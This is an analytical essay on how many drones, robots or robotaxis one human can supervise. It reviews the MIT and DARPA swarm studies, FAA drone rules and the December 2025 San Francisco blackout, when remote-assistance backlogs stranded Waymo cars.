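Cummings and Mitchell took their waiting times from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes it in full. Twelve participants each supervised four simulated drones that attacked air-defence sites. Nine were military officers or in officer training, but none had operated a military drone. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The participants answered questions from a simulated commander and changed the plans when something unexpected happened, such as the appearance of a new target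 or threat area.

Three participants worked with each of four kinds of decision support:

| Name | Level on the ten-point scale | What participants had |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of targets and times |
| Passive | 2 | The same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and a suggested change for each |
| Super active | 6 | The timeline, with automatic arming and firing unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds |

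The last of these is called management by exception. After at least 90 minutes of training, everyone flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 unexpected changes and one with 13.

In the busier mission, the super active group had the highest scores, but only its lead over the active group was statistically significant. Its drones also spent the least time waiting. Its members had the best ratings for awareness of the current situation, but were no better than the others at projecting what would happen next. Mitchell and colleagues explain the awareness ratings by noting that these participants had fewer actions to take, which left them more time to watch the map.

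The waiting times were short partly because of what the experimenters counted as waiting. A drone accumulated waiting time when a participant forgot to fire and left it circling over its target. A drone that fires on its own schedule can't lose time this way. Management by exception removes this delay, but it also lets the system act even when nobody has checked the action.

Mitchell and colleagues write in their summary that drones destroyed friendly targets more often in the super active group. In the experiment, these were targets that headquarters had removed from the list in a message with an audible alert. The proposed cause is complacency, meaning that participants left arming and firing to the computer without watching it closely. This is plausible, since a participant who missed the message and did nothing would have allowed the strike.

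The numbers don't establish this, however, because there were only eight wrongful strikes, seven of them in the busier mission, and the differences between the four groups were nowhere near significant (p = 0.878). The manual group, who fired every weapon themselves, made the most wrongful strikes. Mitchell and colleagues attribute those errors to high workload or to a scanning routine that had become automatic. The super active group also correctly cancelled 13 attacks. They used the veto button for only five of these and otherwise deleted the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that they understood the situation well, which fits poorly with the claim that they were complacent.

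The active group's results were a surprise, because many earlier experiments had favoured this kind of collaboration between person and computer. Its members could ask headquarters to postpone a strike. A request made 15 minutes before the deadline was almost certain to succeed, but one made just before it was certain to fail. The timeline highlighted future busy periods, and members kept trying to perfect the whole schedule, often requesting postponements until the last moment. Meanwhile they neglected the map, and in many cases let drones fly straight through threat areas. The computer's suggestions had shortened individual interactions but created a new task that took up the time saved.

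Overloaded participants either abandoned a drone or tried to keep all four going. One participant left a drone circling for over seven minutes, so it missed its three remaining targets, but kept two of the others close to their best routes. Those who tried to keep all four going missed most of their deadlines. One of them eventually gave up on one drone's targets and then did much better with the other three. An overloaded operator may therefore do better by deliberately dropping one system than by giving every system too little attention.

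Lost situation awareness caused 63% of all waiting in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the busier mission into their formula, the estimated capacity fell by 36% for the super active group and by up to 67% for the others. Participants' scores also fell as unnoticed waiting rose (a correlation of −0.89), partly because the two measures overlap, since a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting time.

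Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there will be a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles become. This doesn't follow from the formula alone. If neglect time doubles and waiting times stay the same, capacity nearly doubles. There is a limit only if operators lose track of more as they supervise more vehicles, or as each vehicle runs longer without them. This may well be true, but every participant had four drones, so the experiment could not show it.

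### From one vehicle to twelve

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni et al., 2007) compared the largest number of vehicles that one operator controlled effectively in different simulation studies. Software handled basic flight control in all of them, but the studies differed in whether the operator or software handled navigation and the mission itself, such as choosing targets.

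| Navigation | Mission | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Software, with the operator's approval | Operator | 2 |
| Operator | Software, with approval | 2 |
| Software, mostly with approval | Software, mostly with approval | 4 or 5 |
| Software alone | Software, with approval or subject to veto | 8 |
| Software alone | Software, with approval | 12 |

Capacity rises with automation, but the rows also differ in other ways. The twelve vehicles in the last row were cruise missiles, which make one-way flights and give the operator little time to do more than choose a goal. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation after the experiments had been run, and most of the original experimenters used expert judgement to decide whether performance was acceptable.

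They also report an estimate that accounts for drawbacks such as fuel use, missed targets and delays. For drones attacking air defences, the estimated best number per operator was between two and four, with performance getting significantly worse beyond about five. Capacity measured this way is lower than the largest number someone can keep in the air, because an additional drone may add more to these drawbacks than it contributes to the mission.

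Results on management by exception conflict. In experiments from 2002 and 2004 with up to four drones, Ruff and colleagues found that management by consent, in which the software waits for approval, gave better performance, situation awareness and trust. Management by exception did better in the MIT experiment, but the level 4 alternative also included the distracting highlights, so the experiment did not cleanly compare consent with exception.

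With management by consent, operators can get used to accepting proposals that are usually correct. When this happened in a 2006 study that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, drones attacked more things that were not targets. With management by exception, the system acts unless the operator vetoes it, so a wrong attack can go ahead just because the operator isn't paying attention. The US Army's Patriot missile system was running in this mode when it shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Its operators had about 15 seconds to veto an attack, but the short time was only one of several causes. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they had too little training.

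### Different kinds of system

Almost all of these studies used identical vehicles. Nehme and Cummings considered the general problem of mixed vehicles and tasks mathematically intractable and simulated it instead. In their description, an operator decides, knowingly or not, how often to look at each vehicle, how long to spend on it, whether to group similar vehicles in her mind, and which to help first. The last choice is fairly simple when the vehicles are identical. When they differ, she might help whichever has waited longest or whichever has the most important task, and the time she loses switching may depend on which two vehicles she switches between.

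In their simulation, the effect of replacing a uniform team with a mixed one depended heavily on how busy the operator became. Mixed teams that made her less busy could perform better under some strategies. This result agrees with the sum of shares. If an operator swaps a system A for a system B, she gains time even though her systems are less alike. *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues, 2008) later checked a simulation model of this kind against an experiment and used it to predict performance with various mixed teams.

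This leaves open whether variety itself makes the operator's work harder. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, tested this with two kinds of automated assistant. One recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a task, and the other kept a ship on course and needed a person to judge when something was wrong. Twelve students worked with one assistant at a time or two at once, of the same or different types, and did the same number of tasks in every condition.

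| Average self-rating | One at a time, same type | One at a time, mixed | Two at once, same type | Two at once, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 38.6 | 41.0 | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| Situation awareness | 24.7 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 15.1 |
| Being out of the loop | 12.3 | 13.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Having two assistants at once raised workload by about 8.5 points, while mixing types raised it by 2.7. Mixing also lowered situation awareness, but only with two assistants at once. On these figures, the number of systems matters more than their variety. In a second experiment with 22 students, workload was again slightly higher and awareness lower when types were mixed, but neither difference was significant. Variety may have a real but small downside, at least with two assistants and as measured by the students' own ratings. Those ratings might also miss mode errors, because people often don't notice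 making them.

The second experiment also varied transparency, or how much of a system's reasoning the operator can see. When the assistants showed more than a bare recommendation or warning, average workload fell from about 42 to 36 and accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%. Xu and colleagues recommend transparency as an inexpensive improvement. However, the more transparent displays also automated some of the students' work. The vehicle assistant displayed scores that students otherwise had to calculate from a formula, and the ship system analysed abnormal readings instead of just flagging them. The gain may therefore have come partly from this extra automation. Either way, an operator who can see more quickly why a system needs her attention has a shorter interaction time, and so a higher fan-out.

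### How well the predictions hold up

The MIT experiment never varied the number of drones, so it could not test fan-out as a prediction. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme varied the number of robots in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, but they tested a more detailed model because they judged that neglect and interaction times alone leave out too much. Their 64 participants each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a building. After eight minutes the building blew up, destroying any robots still inside. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a US city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting camera images.

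Teams collected more objects as they grew from two robots to six, but teams of eight did not collect significantly more than teams of six. Larger teams also tended to leave more robots behind in the explosion. The useful limit therefore depends on how serious it is to lose a robot. If robots are cheap, six may be better than four, but if losing one is a disaster, the additional objects may not be worth it.

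The model replaces the two average durations with samples from a log of real missions. Crandall and colleagues recorded which robot the participant was helping at each moment and which of 22 states each robot was in. From this log they sampled what happened to robots during and after an interaction, how long participants took to choose the next robot, and which one they chose. They then used these samples to simulate thousands of missions. To predict the effect of a new aid, they edited the samples. For example, software that suggested cities saved about five seconds per search, so they shortened the searches in the samples to match.

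They built the model from data on participants who had no aids. They then used it to predict the number of objects collected and robots lost at four team sizes under each of three other designs: one with the city suggestions, one with robots that chose their own goals unless the operator vetoed them within 15 seconds, and one with both. Of these 24 predictions, 22 fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the measured averages.

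This is a good result, but each design had only 16 participants, so the intervals leave room for sizeable errors. For the design with both aids, the model also predicted too many objects and too few losses at every team size. With the self-directed robots alone, it predicted that small teams would lose fewer robots, but they lost more. Crandall and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted the robots too much. The model cannot represent trust, so it could miss complacency that more automation might bring.

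Their model and the fan-out formula both treat the systems as independent. Suppose, in the invented example, that one of the B systems needs an extra 20-second interaction each time the operator finishes with system A. A needs her every 90 seconds, so this raises her load by about 22 percentage points, from 83% to about 106%, although none of the three systems has become slower or less reliable. Measuring fan-out separately for each system would not reveal the problem.

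The formula also uses averages, which assumes that demand is steady. An operator who is busy for only half of an hour may still fail if most of the requests arrive within five minutes. Requests clustered in this way during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when many robotaxis asked for help at once. The remaining assumption is that the operator attends to the right system. The active group at MIT shows how a display can draw attention to the wrong place, and system-wide trust can have the same effect.

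### Too little work, and sharing it out

People lose situation awareness when they are bored, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge, but the formula implies that a low load is harmless and leaves room for more systems. An operator with only the four C systems would be busy 20% of the time. If her attention drifts, systems will wait longer before she notices them, and she will have less spare capacity than the formula implies. Both very low and very high loads could then leave systems waiting.

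Mitchell and colleagues had expected to see this in the super active group. They didn't, which they explain by saying that all the participants had plenty to do, so any relief helped. The experiment therefore couldn't show how little work is too little. It did show that fewer actions don't always mean more spare attention, since the super active group answered the commander's questions about as slowly as the manual group, perhaps because keeping track of the automation took mental effort.

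A second operator can share a load that is too high for one person, but the two must then spend time coordinating. In the invented example with reorientation time, one operator could take system A and the four C systems (63% of her time) while a colleague takes the three B systems (43%). If each also spends 10% of the time updating the other, their loads rise to 73% and 53%, and the first operator is over the 70% mark again. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) uses a desktop simulation of remotely piloted aircraft to examine how the complexity of the work grows when several operators must coordinate several aircraft.

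How the operators divide the systems also matters. Nehme and Cummings give the example of two operators who must take two sets of images and mark two targets. Each operator could specialise in one kind of task or do one of each, and Nehme and Cummings expect the results to differ. Specialists avoid switching between kinds of task, but if all the problems arise in one kind, one operator is overloaded while the other has little to do.

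Mekdeci and Cummings (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control*, varied team structure and how often outside events arrived. Their simulation matched the measured results within the 95% confidence interval in all four conditions, but they wanted more data before relying on it to predict other teams' performance.

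## One commander and more than a hundred robots: the DARPA field exercises

In the simulation studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared, one operator could effectively control at most twelve vehicles. In November 2021, at Fort Campbell in Tennessee, one operator at a time directed a group of real and simulated robots that sometimes numbered more than a hundred. The event was the last of six field exercises in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran to help small infantry units use large teams of robots in cities.

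Two contractors, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, each built a swarm, and together they brought more than 300 robots, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the operators on Raytheon BBN's team, whom they call swarm commanders, and concluded that one person can supervise 100 heterogeneous robots.

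### The robots and their mission

The team used small, fairly cheap robots: wheeled rovers at about $3,600 each and four models of drone at about $750 to $3,900 each. They carried different cameras and sensors. Simulated robots appeared on the same map as the real ones and took the same commands.

The robots searched a mock town for printed markers that stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and clues. In a typical mission they gathered clues, then located an important target and secured it. Some markers could "neutralise" a robot by Bluetooth, after which a drone flew home and a rover drove to a "medic" to be revived. Software could identify the markers by looking up a code, which made the commander's job easier. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real people and objects might make more errors and so increase the commander's workload.

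The number of robots active at once was often well below the number available. On 16 November, when senior visitors came to watch, the team had 91 real robots and planned to launch them all immediately. In the first 35 minutes, 74 set out, but many were soon neutralised. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The next day, a commander had more than 100 robots carrying out orders at the same time, but these were all simulated. The largest shift, on 18 November, had 140 real and 50 simulated robots, of which 110 were deployed, but two commanders shared the work.

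Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* mentions up to 250 vehicles deployed simultaneously. The records of the final exercise don't show a shift with that many vehicles. They support the more modest claim that one trained person can use about a hundred different robots over the course of a mission.

### How a play works

Commanders gave most of their orders as plays, which are preset plans for a group of robots. Adams and colleagues call these plays "tactics". One tactic, Surveil, sends robots to inspect a building or an area.

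To start this play, the commander puts on a virtual-reality headset and sees a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander can turn, move and enlarge with handheld controllers. The commander points at a building and picks Surveil from a menu. The commander can also draw the area to search and specify which robots should go, either individually or by a label that several robots share. Otherwise, the software chooses.

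A central program called the dispatcher then picks nearby robots with the right equipment. Inspecting the outside of a building, for example, requires drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each robot plans its own route and avoids obstacles, and a drone with a low battery can swap places with another.

While the play runs, its robots appear as a group in one colour. The commander can stop the play, call robots back or give them a new play. If a robot is blocked for a long time, the commander can "nudge" it, which makes it move a set distance and plan a new route. Pointing at a single robot shows its battery level, equipment and current task.

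Before a mission, the team also combined plays into a mission plan and tested it in simulation. Some plays started when the commander gave a signal, and others when an earlier play finished. The commander chose when to signal but could not restructure the plan during the mission, and so responded to surprises by issuing separate plays.

A play combines several levels of automation. The commander decides which building to search, and the software can choose the robots and send them without needing approval. The commander can also name the robots, which makes that part of the job manual, so plays are a form of adaptable automation.

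### Why plays change the count

The opening plan on 16 November used eight plays for its 91 robots, or about eleven robots per play. Fan-out looks very different if the operator attends to plays instead of individual robots.

As an invented example, suppose a commander has 80 robots in eight plays, and each play needs 20 seconds of attention every five minutes. The plays take up 160 of the available 300 seconds, or 53% of the commander's time. If each robot needed its own 20 seconds, the total would be 1,600 seconds, more than five times what is available.

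But some robots will need individual help. If one in twenty gets stuck in each five-minute period and each takes 30 seconds to free, the four stuck robots raise the load to 93%. With 160 robots in the same eight plays, eight would get stuck and the load would be 133%. Plays reduce the work of giving routine orders, but the number of robots needing individual help still grows with the total number of robots.

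The commanders' accounts fit this. Both said that choosing individual robots for a play increased their workload, and one called it tedious and error-prone. In an early shift with both real and simulated robots, the dispatcher assigned them without distinguishing between the two, so one commander had to pick out only simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. This commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust automatic allocation and had to constantly select robots for plays by hand.

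### Estimating workload from the body

Adams and colleagues divided workload into five components: cognitive, speech, auditory, visual and physical. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone recorded the commander's speech and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks converted 30-second stretches of these signals into estimates for the components, and the software combined them into an overall estimate every five seconds:

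workload = 100 × (measured components + substitutes for missing components) / 70.4

In the model of the task that the experimenters used as a reference, the maximum score is 70.4. They classed scores of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

The visual component was always missing because the commanders could not wear an eye tracker with the headset. The experimenters substituted an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. They did the same for speech in some shifts. When the noise meter failed, they filled the gaps with random values based on its valid readings.

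These substitutions matter because the job depends heavily on vision. If a commander's visual workload rises and falls with the other components, a constant substitute makes the total too low at busy moments and too high at quiet ones, which could hide both overload and underload. However, stress also raises heart rate and breathing, which made some estimates of physical workload too high, so the overall estimate could be too high or too low.

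About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate each component, as well as stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. The ratings gave an average workload of 33 on the rescaled range, compared with 46.6 from the sensors. But ratings ten minutes apart can easily miss a short peak. On 17 November, the only scheduled rating that fell in a period of high workload was missed because of a distraction.

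### Frequent but brief overload

Over twelve shifts, the sensors produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 (3.1%) indicated overload. Adams and colleagues give 3.19%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. At five seconds per estimate, the commanders were overloaded for about 31 minutes out of 17 hours.

Adams and colleagues also write that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". The two descriptions are compatible because overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts but never lasted longer than four minutes and fifteen seconds at a time. Some periods were more demanding than the average suggests. While the visitors were watching on 16 November, 16% of the estimates indicated overload.

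The number of robots is a poor guide to which shifts were hardest, as these seven show:

| Shift in November 2021 | Robots listed before the mission | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 31 real | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 real | 2.3% |
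| 18th, 13:30 (two commanders) | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% |

The same commander worked both shifts on the 11th and was overloaded much more often with 26 robots than with 80. The longest overload came in an earlier shift on the 17th, while the communications network was failing and the commander was trying to issue orders with only 30 simulated robots available. Later in that shift, more than 100 simulated robots were carrying out orders and the commander's workload was mostly normal. However, simulated robots don't block each other's paths, so they probably need less help than real ones.

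The shifts also differed in missions, weather and technical faults, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of adding robots. They do suggest that, with plays, what goes wrong matters more than the number of robots. Both commanders said that talking to teammates added to their workload. Urban Air Mobility News reports research in which communication demands affected operators' performance more than the number of drones did.

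The low workload in the table for the two-commander shift reflects only one of the commanders, because the sensors did not record the other. The recorded commander said that sharing the swarm had lowered their workload. The other said that it had raised theirs, because they had to explain their actions and work out which commander had caused events near the boundary between the two areas.

### What a successful mission doesn't show

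Only two people served as commanders, and both had been helping to develop the system since 2017. They used its interface for three to eight hours a week and understood it well enough to repair a display fault during a mission. Their results show what an expert can do, but not how long a soldier or firefighter would need to train or how well they would do afterwards.

The commander also had help. A colleague set up the dispatcher, others watched for safety and changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived neutralised drones. A team member told the commander which plans and plays to issue. The exercise therefore shows that one person can give orders to a large swarm, but not that one person can run the whole mission.

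Adams and colleagues judge success by whether the commanders completed their missions. They report no score for how well the missions went and no controlled comparison with a smaller swarm. On 16 November, part of the team's goal was to launch every working robot and keep activity high for the visitors. Mission completion is also a lenient test of supervision, because a swarm can succeed even if several robots fail and nobody notices.

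Noticing one misbehaving robot may be the hardest part of managing by plays. The commander "really was interacting with things as a collective, not as individuals", Raytheon BBN's Shane Clark said in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*. This saves attention as long as the robots in a group behave as expected. But finding out what individual robots were doing was hard work, even when the commander set out to do it. The highest workload estimate on 16 November came when the commander was trying to find out which drones were still blocked, and whether returning robots had finished their task or been neutralised. The longest overload that day came while the commander was checking how many robots were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

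The exercise did not test whether commanders would notice a fault that they weren't looking for. On 17 November, one model of drone began falling in strong wind while the commander had no position data, and team members soon asked for a recall. People on the ground can see a drone fall, but it would be much harder to detect that a drone had inspected the wrong wall and reported finding nothing, because its play would appear to have worked.

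### One pilot, many delivery drones

Delivery companies also want one person to supervise many drones. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibits this under section 107.35 of its drone rules. The FAA therefore funded a study by ASSURE, a research alliance of universities. The study, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), which Adams also helped write, reviews about 100 publications and finds no field study in which drones flew missions like those that companies plan. The experiments used groups of two to twenty vehicles.

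ASSURE then simulated the workload of someone supervising up to 100 delivery drones that flew independently. The maximum number of drones and the number launched together often had the largest effects on workload, but most effects were small or absent. This is partly because the researchers changed how the software models workload. It normally adds the same amount for each extra drone, but they used a logarithmic curve based on visual search. On such a curve, going from 10 drones to 100 adds only as much workload as going from 1 to 10.

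ASSURE also analysed a mission in which up to 11 drones of different kinds cooperate to light controlled fires along a ridge. The supervisor had nearly twice as many distinct tasks as with the delivery drones, largely because the people and drones had to coordinate. A limit based only on the number of drones would not account for much of what makes the job difficult. ASSURE concluded that more questions had to be resolved before the FAA could introduce substantial rules for one person supervising several drones.

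Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, later tested pilots on a simulator from the delivery company Wing. Workload did not differ significantly between 25–30 drones in the air and 80–100. The experimenters concluded that this "debunks" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, which is too strong a claim because only six pilots took part in the condition with more drones, and they always did it second, so practice may have offset some of the extra load. The unexpected events in the test were nearby crewed aircraft and bad weather. Like the OFFSET exercise, it did not test whether a pilot would notice one faulty drone.

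Most commercial drones must also stay within sight of the pilot or other observers unless the FAA grants a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The agency published the proposal in August 2025 but missed a deadline of 1 February 2026, partly because of a government shutdown and a reopened consultation, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

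The FAA sent the final rule to the government's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, but its contents were not public at the time (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The agency has until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Part 108 would add to the existing drone rules rather than replace them, so the ban on one person operating several drones would still cover flights under the older rules unless the FAA also changed section 107.35.

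## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: many robotaxis asking for help at once

US rules restrict how many drones one person may operate, but no federal standard governs the people who help robotaxis remotely. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the leading US robotaxi service, employs remote assistants who respond to requests from cars across its whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused so many cars to send requests that the assistants fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for responses.

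### How the cars got stuck

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark on major roads.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes. These requests surged during the outage and created a backlog, and some cars waited in place for an answer.

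Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that each lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stoppages with cars. Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 cars entered the outage zone, so each made about nine successful crossings and two long stops on average.

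People had to retrieve stranded cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews answering calls to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for these delays too. The callers knew which cars were blocking fire engines, so the delays held up the information Waymo most needed to decide which cars to free first.

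Accounts differ on when the trouble began. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had coped with the early part of the blackout and that requests for help built up towards evening. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said that problems with the cars began almost immediately. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of San Francisco Chronicle reporting, Waymo said at 4 p.m. that it was still carrying passengers, and at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted the company's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., nearly five hours after the outage began.

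Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. Waymo said at the hearing that it had wanted passengers to finish their trips. The utility's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

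### A car that stops to ask

A Waymo car normally runs near the top of the ten-point scale, since it drives without anyone's approval. When it requests confirmation at a dark signal, it drops to roughly level 5, because it waits for a human assistant's approval. The match isn't exact, because Waymo's software can reject the assistant's advice.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants only respond to requests and don't continuously monitor any car. A car that is driving well therefore takes up none of their time, and their workload depends on how often cars fall back to the lower level and how long each request takes.

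Waymo introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, as a precaution, and says that it worked in smaller outages. Such a rule creates little work when a company has a few dozen cars, but with hundreds of cars in one city, a single event can trigger hundreds of requests, even though each car behaves as before.

The fallback also depends on waiting being safe, but a car that waits in an intersection is an obstacle until it moves. The designers had chosen waiting as a cautious action for one car, but it became hazardous when many cars did it at once and the answers came late.

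In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith thinks this bears on how to classify the cars. He uses the levels of driving automation from the engineering society SAE, which differ from the ten-point scale. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it, while a level 4 system can handle such situations itself. If a car keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or gets itself into a suitably safe state, Smith would call it level 4. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. On that view, a car's level depends partly on what it does when nobody answers, which passengers and regulators rarely see on an ordinary day.

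### How a short surge becomes a long wait

In this invented example, ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can clear 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute, randomly and independently. Then a blackout raises the rate to 40 a minute for half an hour.

| Minutes since the blackout | Requests arriving per minute | Backlog | Wait for the newest request |
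|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | Negligible |
| 10 | 40 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | Falls from 40 to 10 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 60 | 10 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | Negligible |

The backlog grows by 20 requests a minute during the surge. Afterwards it shrinks by only 10 a minute, because the assistants still have to handle normal requests. A half-hour surge therefore disrupts the service for an hour and a half, and the 1,800 requests that arrive in that time wait 15 minutes on average.

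A manager who looked only at ordinary days before the blackout could reasonably conclude that ten assistants were more than enough. They are busy only half the time, and because they work as a shared pool, someone is nearly always free and the average wait is a fraction of a second. Even at 19 requests a minute, when the assistants are busy 95% of the time, the average wait is under a minute.

That conclusion depends on the requests being independent. If each car gets confused for its own reasons, the requests are usually spread out over time, and the total stays close to its average. In a blackout, the requests no longer average out because every car in the area meets dark signals at the same time. Waiting times from an ordinary month don't show how many cars one event could stop.

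If the company stops the surge after 10 minutes instead of 30, the backlog peaks at 200 and clears 20 minutes later. The total time that cars spend waiting falls from 27,000 minutes to 3,000, so a surge one third as long causes one ninth as much waiting. This supports Koopman's argument for an early suspension, although cars on their way to a depot still have to get through dark intersections.

Twenty assistants would have prevented the backlog, but they would be idle three quarters of the time on a normal day. Halving either the time per request or the number of requests would work equally well. The example leaves out some features of a real fleet. A waiting car usually won't meet another dark signal, which limits the backlog, but it can hold up other cars and so create new requests.

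### Robotaxis blocking robotaxis

The overload had a shared cause and involved no interaction between the cars except competition for the assistants' time. It could have happened with every car in a different neighbourhood, and enough assistants would have prevented it. But some robotaxis also blocked others. Smith noticed this in the images from that Saturday and says he has experienced it himself.

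A resident told Fortune that he saw five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Six cars blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. A cluster alone doesn't prove that the cars were blocking each other, because they may all have stopped for the same dark signal.

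When cars block each other, the order in which assistants help them matters. Suppose car A stops at the edge of a dark intersection and requests confirmation. Car B then enters from the side street, stops halfway across and requests confirmation too. If the assistants answer requests in order of arrival, A gets permission first but can't move because B is in the way. A may have to send another request and go to the back of the queue while B is still waiting for its first answer. Releasing B first would free both cars.

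More assistants would shorten the delay, but they could still waste time on cars that can't move. They need to see which car is holding up which. Smith points out that this may be difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

The two problems can make each other worse. The longer a car waits in an intersection for an answer, the more likely it is to block other cars, which then join the queue for help. Nobody has published how many of the 1,593 stoppages arose this way, so the cars' effects on each other could have been a large part of the event or only its most visible part.

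### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Waymo published these figures and gave the staffing number to members of Congress who had asked about its overseas staff. About half the assistants are in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

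The ratio is probably higher now if staffing has stayed the same. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* puts the fleet at more than 3,800, which would mean at least 54 vehicles per assistant. Jalopnik writes that Waymo employs only 70 assistants, but 70 is Waymo's figure for those on duty at one time, so the total workforce must be larger.

Forty-three vehicles is far more than the twelve one operator managed in the drone simulations, but these assistants don't have to keep track of the cars between requests. If a request takes 30 seconds, as in the invented example, an assistant with 43 cars stays below the 70% mark as long as each car asks for help less than about once every half hour. No one outside the companies knows whether real cars ask that rarely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies,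 found that all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

Of the 70 assistants, only those on the Event Response Team, which is based in the United States, can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). An assistant in Manila may be able to confirm that a car can cross, but a car that needs someone to move it has to wait for this smaller team.

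Judging by Waymo's figures, a shortage of assistants may not fully explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had happened between the start of the outage and the 6 p.m. pause, and each had needed a confirmation, assistants would have received about 24 requests a minute. Seventy assistants taking 30 seconds per request could clear 140 a minute. They would fall behind at 24 a minute only if each request took about three minutes.

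This check is rough because it uses the February staffing level and leaves out requests from other cities and from cars that never got across. Still, it means the requests probably came in sharp bursts, took minutes to resolve, or had to be repeated, unless far fewer people were available that day. Long handling times are plausible, since Missy Cummings, who led the MIT drone experiments, estimates that robotaxi incidents in San Francisco take about 20 minutes each to resolve, according to GSMinfo.

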